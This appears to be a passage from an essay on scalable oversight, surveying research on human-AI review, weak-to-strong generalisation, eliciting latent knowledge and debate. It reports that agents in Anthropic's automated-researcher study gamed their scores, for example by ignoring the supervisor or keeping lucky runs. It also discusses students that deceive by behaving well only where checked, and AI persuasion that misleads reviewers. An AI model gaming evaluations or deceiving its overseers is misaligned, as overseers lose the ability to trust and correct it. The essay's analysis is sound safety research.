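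Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on MMLU, people were less likely to be right when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others from four options. They would score about 57% alone, like Bowman's participants. If they took the model's answer instead of guessing, they would score about 80%, assuming the model was as accurate on those questions as on the whole set. The model would probably be less accurate on them, but a person can still beat it by ten points or more without evaluating any of its arguments. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

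The QuALITY result is harder to explain this way. Participants asked the model for quotations, then searched the story for them. With half an hour to read, they could have answered most questions themselves, so the model saved them time on work they understood.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that ordinary people can't answer well. Each question had two options. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time.

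In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have done better by copying its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

Some participants did catch the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, a person reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when the experimenters asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would fail against a stronger system whose wrong answers are consistent.

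The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

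After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But people who had seen the answer first seem to have treated support for part of it as support for all of it. The later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the problem.

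Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that reviewers should form their own view before reading the system's answer.

In the paper's 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues write that their negative results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They also used models from 2023. A newer model would write better research suggestions, and probably more convincing wrong answers too.

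### When overruling a better system lowers accuracy

Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a system is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of the questions, made up of 4% where the person is right and 19% where the system is right. If the person's answer is used whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Overruling the system helps only if the person can pick out disagreements in which their own answer is right more than half the time.

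*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. Compared with the better partner alone, teams did 0.46 better when that partner was the person and 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

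One set of experiments illustrates both cases. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. In classifying bird pictures, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people contribute less as the capability gap grows, because they have fewer mistakes to correct and are worse at recognising those that remain.

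Accuracy is not always the right measure for a supervisor, though. Needless blocks, like the steering agent's false alarms, can be worth accepting to stop one disaster if each wastes only a few minutes.

People might also improve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that teams did better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people had this feedback and worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so the feedback may not have caused the differences. The company's reviewers would learn quickly that a test had failed, but very slowly that a design was bad.

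#### Help that removes useful disagreement

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people on work closer to supervision, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. It collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the majority view of three people on each. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

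People's errors also correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). So if a company's model judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding people may help more than adding another model, even if the people are slightly less accurate. But Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models do badly, so people would probably add less on other tasks.

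They then tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was sure of. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy was about 37% without help and 21% with Sonnet's candidates. With Gemini's help, it fell from 36% to 22%. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a company that tracked only that figure wouldn't notice that its reviewers had stopped catching the model's mistakes. (The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.)

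Including the right answer among the candidates did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was correct, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but did not significantly improve it where the model was wrong.

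In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), help worked better when people saw the evidence an AI had found without its reasoning or verdict. On the cases where the AI was least confident, this helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. A steering agent that assists staff could work the same way, by showing them the relevant code and test results and withholding its opinion until they have recorded their own.

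### Why a person's agreement is weak evidence

A capable system can also change a reviewer's mind by arguing well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

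Debaters who had lost to an AI remained less persuasive than it was, even after two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practise against it. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. In another study, AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

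These were mostly opinions on public policy, which can't be checked against an answer key or by running tests. A code reviewer can check some of what the system claims, which should make the reviewer harder to persuade. But the AI was arguing for a position chosen in advance, and would have done so whether or not the position was right. If a system can also persuade a reviewer that a bad design is good, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence about the design.

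As an invented example, suppose 90% of designs are sound. A reviewer who reads only the design approves 70% of sound ones and 20% of unsound ones, so 97% of approved designs are sound. After hearing the system's case for the design, the reviewer approves 95% of sound ones and 80% of unsound ones. Now only 91% of approved designs are sound, compared with 90% before any review. Training the system on such approvals could make the problem worse, because the system may learn to mislead its reviewers.

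Short explanations might help, because much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of its replies. But with that volume limited, the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these accuracy figures depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the answers were wrong. The error rate can be higher for very hard questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI published corrections addressing errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, found tests that reject correct solutions.

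Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions and the system is wrong on a different 5%, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, five in six are right. A company that trusts the key would then penalize the system mostly for correct answers. People can use the disagreements to find errors in the key, as long as someone can still work out which answer is right.

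### Too much to read

Reviewers can fall behind even when they understand the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled.

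The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

By these figures, the number of pull requests with written comments still rose by roughly two thirds, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. People did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic.

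A company with this problem can hire reviewers, check a random sample, or reserve human review for changes that could do serious damage. None of these measures would have helped Recchia's freelancers, who had 20 minutes for each question. The second group could take longer, but few did. Before paying for more reviewing hours, the billing company could plant some faults and give a few reviewers unlimited time to find them. If they still miss the faults, more hours won't help.

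### What people can do without judging the whole

Specialists can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong even when they don't know the right one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, describe a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. They show how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

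Suppose the billing company investigates a series of failures, each with one of five possible causes, and has a specialist for each cause. For each failure, it picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the cause lies in their field. If the specialist says no, the company checks whether the coding system had blamed that field. With K possible causes,

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × share of cases in which the system avoided the ruled-out cause − (K − 2)

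If the system avoided the ruled-out cause in 95% of cases, its estimated accuracy is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 80%. This is because a wrong answer has a one in four chance of being the cause the specialist ruled out, so a system with a 20% error rate would pick the ruled-out cause in only 5% of cases.

Each partial judgement carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. The estimate needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial judgements to be as precise as one from n full answers, where A is the system's accuracy. Here that is 4.75 times as many. An error of one percentage point in the measured share also becomes an error of four points in the estimate. Yin and colleagues report that the estimate can also serve as a signal for improving an AI agent.

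Partitioned supervision works when the possible answers are known in advance and each belongs to somebody's field. But many faults in large software come from interactions between parts that belong to different fields. The payment code and the network code may each be correct, yet a network delay can make the payment code charge a customer twice. Each specialist could truthfully say that the fault isn't in their part. The estimate also describes the system's record over many cases, so it can't show whether one particular design is safe.

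People can test outcomes without understanding how the system produces them. The company could run the old and new billing software side by side for a month, with only the old one charging customers, and compare the invoices. An accountant who has never programmed can see that two totals differ. If a random sample of 10,000 customers shows no double charges, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. With a million customers, that rate could still mean almost 300 double charges. The test also cannot reveal faults that appear only after the switch, or rule out that the system behaves differently when it detects a trial.

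People can also decide what the system is for and what it may access. Managers at the company know, without reading code, which customers it most needs to keep and how long billing can be down. They can forbid access to the live database, cap the refunds the software may issue in a day, and keep backups where the coding system can't reach them. An ordinary program can enforce the refund cap, whatever reasons the system gives for exceeding it. Choosing the limits takes some foresight, because a refund cap won't stop a fault that overcharges customers. But the list of limits may fit on one page, so the staff can argue over every line before the coding system starts work.

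## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The billing company could also have its steering agent label thousands of modules as sound or flawed, then train a much stronger model on those labels and use it as a reviewer. A model that copied the agent perfectly would repeat its mistakes, but strong models trained this way are often more accurate than the labels they learned from. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

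### An experiment from 2023

Researchers at OpenAI designed the experiment that most later work builds on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of a human supervisor and a large one in place of a system that surpasses people. For each task they did the following:

1. Fine-tune a small base model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
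2. Have the supervisor label new examples, including some it gets wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large base model on those labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could have achieved. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

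If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. It is also 0.5 if the supervisor scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling is 90%.

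All the models came from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in pre-training, the stage that produces a base model by training it to predict the next token.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer two-option questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
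| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to a steering agent's job. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew while the supervisor stayed the same, so a company that upgraded only its student would waste a growing share of the student's ability.

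Burns and colleagues then tried three ways to improve the results. The first added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though on a few datasets it had little effect or did some harm. The second was a chain in which each model trained a slightly larger one. It helped in chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The third gave the student extra next-token training on ChatGPT conversations with the human ratings removed, which raised PGR in reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2.

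"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also lists two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human text, so they could easily learn to repeat human mistakes. GPT-4 had no such practice at imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had probably seen questions much like the test questions in its pre-training data. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human judgement, and if a model learned to answer them by trial and error, that ability might be harder to draw out.

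The team partly tested the second concern with image models. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a stronger model that had learned from unlabeled images. PGR was still about 0.4 to 0.6, so the effect doesn't require the student to have seen the task's answers before.

### What the student has to know already

The usual explanation is that the strong model already represents the concept, and the weak labels only indicate which concept to use. Suppose a large model learned in pre-training to distinguish code that can charge a customer twice from code that can't, as well as long functions from short ones and tidy code from untidy code. Labels that are right 80% of the time may be enough to show which of these distinctions the company cares about, even though they would be a poor way to teach a model what a double charge is.

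Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this in the models' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes that activity as input, to predict the correct answers. The probe was right 72% of the time on the base model and 78% on a model fine-tuned with weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%. So fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity.

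If this explanation is right, a large network without much pre-training should fail to outperform its weak supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training. Smaller models labelled which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful, and each snapshot learned from these labels through a linear layer. Early snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than their supervisor. Later ones did better than it, until their scores levelled off and fluctuated. How well a linear probe could read helpfulness or harmlessness from a snapshot predicted the snapshot's success better than its pre-training loss did.

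The early failures are not very surprising, because a barely trained network is not yet capable, even if it is large. The levelling-off is more informative, and Yao and colleagues also prove a version of it for a simplified model. In that model, pre-training puts the student close enough to the right answer for the weak labels to pull it closer, but only up to a point. Part of the remaining error in their bound grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias. Halving the bias would cut that part to a quarter, but further training on the same supervisor's labels would not remove it.

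Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this selection in two-layer networks. Their strong model starts with a small set of directions that includes the right feature, but has not yet singled it out. They prove that training on weak labels can find the feature with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in that set. If s is 100, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether the full input has ten thousand dimensions or ten million. The strong model also keeps the features it had learned for other tasks, provided those tasks have enough neurons of their own.

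However, the theorem shows only that weak labels can efficiently pick out a concept the student has partly learned. It does not guarantee that the student's error will be lower than its weak supervisor's.

### How disagreement with the supervisor can help

Other theoretical work explains how a student can end up more accurate. Suppose a student fits its supervisor's labels as closely as it can, but can only represent some of the patterns in them. If errors are measured by their average square, and the student could represent the truth exactly, then for a linear student

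student's error = supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, made up of 3 that the student can reproduce and 2 that it can't. Training passes on only the part the student can reproduce, so the student's error is 3 and its disagreement with the supervisor is 2. This is Pythagoras's theorem, with the two parts of the error at right angles. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit the result to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

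The formula is attractive because a company can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers. But if the student can't represent the truth exactly, the gain can be larger or smaller than the disagreement, or even negative, and the company can't tell which without correct answers. A student that has learned the wrong task will also disagree with its supervisor.

The formula also implies that a student able to reproduce every error gains nothing. Large networks can fit almost any set of labels, so something else has to stop them from copying the mistakes. Ending the training early might do this, and so might limiting the number of labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies the second option in linear models. The student is the same kind of model as its teacher and is trained by the same method until it fits the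 labels exactly, but it still beats the teacher if the number of labels falls within certain limits. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it usually learns the teacher's noise as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models in 2025, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain.

So some of the improvement in experiments like OpenAI's may come from filtering out noise, which doesn't require the student to have any knowledge its supervisor lacks. It also means the billing company could make its reviewer worse by collecting more of the agent's verdicts.

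#### The best teacher may not be the most accurate

If a student copies only some of its supervisor's errors, the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches. Suppose one steering agent has an error of 2 and the student would copy all of it, while another has an error of 5 and the student would copy only 1. The company should train on the second agent's labels, even though the first agent is the better reviewer.

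Li and Cai prove that choosing supervisors by their raw errors can leave the student arbitrarily further from the best result it could have reached than the best choice would. Unlabelled data can't solve this problem, however much of it the company has. They construct two situations in which every supervisor gives the same answers and every student makes the same predictions, but the truth differs. The error of a student trained on the first supervisor is 1 higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

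A few correct labels can tell it. With n correct labels, Li and Cai show that

expected loss from an imperfect choice ≤ v² × d / n

where v² bounds the average squared size of the labels, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. For five supervisors and v² = 1, 200 correct labels keep the expected loss below 0.02. The size of the student doesn't matter, so a company might need experts for only a few hundred modules. They do have to be right about those modules, though.

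These results are for linear students and squared error, and the experiments used only synthetic data. In one constructed group of supervisors, a supervisor's accuracy and its value as a teacher had a rank correlation of 0.34. Li and Cai leave open whether the two are as weakly correlated in practice.

### Learning to say what the supervisor would say

The students in the OpenAI experiment copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the two are sometimes wrong together. For example, if a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its student agrees with it 75% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer to at least 15% of the questions. The students began to fit their supervisors' errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping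 training at the best point improved the results significantly, but finding that point required correct answers.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But this may not hold with human supervisors, because pre-training trains language models to predict what people write.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the extreme case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about something it understands better than they do. They want a "direct translator", which reports what the model knows, but they may get a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to that person.

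The two differ only where the people who wrote the labels were wrong, and there the simulator fits the training data better. How much better depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, no model can predict them, and the best it can do is assign 95% probability to the correct label, for an average loss of 0.20 nats. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving any code that contains reassuring comments, a model that has learned the pattern can bring its loss close to zero. Learning the supervisor's blind spots can therefore reduce the student's loss by up to 0.20 nats per label, and more labels make them easier to learn.

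A student could still learn to report the truth if that is easier than working out what the supervisor would believe, and if training ends before it learns where the two differ. Neither condition is certain to hold for a model that understands people in detail. The company would struggle to detect a student that simulates the supervisor instead, because its answers would look right to the people whose beliefs it had learned to predict.

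### Nine copies of Claude work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem like OpenAI's, using two small public models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each copy of Claude had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions it submitted.

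Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents did better when each one began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining a model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps.

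One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows that the weak supervisor may need to contribute little. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that consistently separates the two answers in each pair, regardless of their order. The direction doesn't show which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the weak supervisor on most examples. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the supervisor agree. Finally, without using any labels, it adjusts the student to be confident and to give the same verdict when the answers are swapped. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates where the supervisor is unreliable and relies on the student's own predictions there.

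#### How far the result carries over

The 0.97 is partly a result of how the agents were scored. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever scored well, so they were indirectly using the labels to choose a method. A company whose steering agent is the best judge available would have no correct labels to score against. The comparison with people was also uneven, because two researchers can't work 800 hours in a week.

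Trying the methods on other tasks is therefore a better test. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, and that the code result was about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

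The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full report it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the record-setting method apparently hasn't been tested this way. Wen and colleagues say the model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect they measured those preferences too crudely. That may be right, but so far the method has worked only on small models.

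The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. In coding, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated a method with different random settings and kept the luckiest run. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work.

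### When the supervisor is the stronger model

A second study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), looks like evidence that automated researchers can make powerful models safer. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and compared scores.

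The scoring was stricter than in April. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on several tests, so a method with no improvement on one test scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability. Another copy of Claude read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

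On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents didn't know about. The team then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. When the agents tried to improve scores on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one. But the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

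The study provides very little evidence about what a steering agent could do for a system stronger than itself, because it used a strong model to train weak ones, on problems that public tests could score. The main experiments trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model trained was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024. All of them are far less capable than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also notes that its simulated conversations are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

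The April study did use a weak model to train a strong one, but the researchers were again much more capable than either model. So neither study had a weaker agent work out how to train a stronger one.

### Criticism instead of labels

A weak supervisor might do better if it didn't have to give verdicts. In May 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, proposed that it should only comment on the strong model's answer, for example by pointing out a missing condition. The strong model then revises the answer. (Whether critiques help a weak judge is a separate question.)

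They first tested this without any training. In one pairing, the critic had 3.8 billion parameters and the strong model had 14 billion. Criticism raised the share of correct single answers from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. With another pair of models, the score on 60 competition mathematics problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, although the critic alone solved only 40%.

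Some of this improvement may have come from the chance to revise rather than from the critiques' content. The baseline was a strong model that never revised its answers, and the paper has no test of revision without a critique. In a version of the instruction test that allowed sixteen attempts and required only one success, the model scored 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. It still scored 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. On the science questions, these harmful critiques removed the whole benefit, so their content did matter there.

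Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training:

1. The strong model answers a question several times, and the weak model criticises each answer.
2. The strong model revises its answers.
3. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant.
4. The strong model learns to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it.

Accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed near that level. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

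Step 3 requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct, which limits what we can conclude about weak supervision. If the billing company had a reliable check, it could reward the coding system for passing it, without using the critic. The paper doesn't report how the strong model would have done with that simpler training. Critiques may still help if they lead the model to correct answers it would rarely have found by itself, but the company can't use this method to train on designs that nobody can judge.

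### If the strong model has aims of its own

Nearly all of these experiments train a model with no goal that would lead it to resist training. A base model trained on weak labels might learn something other than what its developers intended, but it isn't hiding this from them. If the coding system acted to preserve a goal of its own, the same training could fail in ways that PGR wouldn't detect.

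The student might, for instance, behave well only where its supervisor can check. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues that documents strong models behaving as intended on questions their weak supervisor understood but remaining misaligned on those it didn't. Suppose the steering agent can reliably judge 80% of modules. A student that labels those correctly, and labels the rest to suit its own goal, would score perfectly on every module the agent could use to test it.

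Training changes a model's weights even when the change conflicts with the model's goal. But labels can only correct behaviour that they contradict, so they can't correct the goal of a deceptively aligned student, which gives the expected answers throughout training.

The most successful methods could also increase the risk from a student with its own aims. The confidence term rewards the student for favoring its own answers over its supervisor's, and the agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 uses the supervisor mainly to choose which end of the student's own scale means "better". This works well if the student's most consistent distinction is between good and bad answers. But a student with its own aims might distinguish just as consistently between answers that serve those aims and answers that don't. Both distinctions would sort most ordinary examples the same way, so a weak supervisor would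 choose the same end of the scale in either case and wouldn't detect the problem.

To check whether the student has merely learned to satisfy the steering agent, the company could hold back questions that its specialists can answer and the agent can't. It would train the student only on the agent's labels and then test it on those questions. A student that had only learned to satisfy the agent should do badly. The test works only if the student can't tell which questions the specialists can check, and it gives no direct evidence about modules that the specialists can't assess either.

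## Do debate, critique and breaking up the task help a weak judge?

If nobody at the billing company can judge a design, nobody can label it for training. The company could instead help the steering agent judge each design. A second strong model could argue against the design or point out its faults, or the agent could split the question into parts small enough for it to answer.

### A contest between two strong models

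Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a game:

1. Two equally capable models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and reinforcement learning trains both to win.

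After training, a model can answer without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the billing project. A critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic questions one step, a call to a library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

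A theorem in the 2018 paper describes how far this could extend a judge's reach. A judge that runs in polynomial time can decide problems in the class P by itself. If a model supplies evidence for it to check, it can decide problems in NP. With two debaters taking turns, it can decide any question of the form

there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a statement x₂ such that … the judge accepts

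If the answer is yes, the debater arguing for yes always has a winning statement. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. Since her total is wrong, so is her count for at least one half, and Bob points to a half she got wrong. After about 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of 10^100 numbers would take only about 333 halvings.

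But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and no known method could count the primes in a range that large in any realistic time. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

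Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. If the debaters examine ten steps at random, they find the error 1% of the time. A dishonest debater could raise the same objection to a sound argument of the same length, so the judge sees almost the same debate in both cases.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it still holds with a few flaws. In their complexity analogy, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast program using random numbers can check. In the worst case, then, debate helps the judge little more than a proof checker would.

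They also think experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even when they can't write out an argument a layperson could check. An engineer may recognise a dangerous design from having seen many failures, and that experience doesn't break down into small steps.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right result.

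#### Two changes to the rules

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract.

The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so nobody has to search for a flaw in an argument that hasn't been spelled out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with similar aims that need only one model, but in the same setting of long computations with access to human judgements.

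Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, lets the argument stay unwritten and changes Bob's job:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, without having to say which is false.
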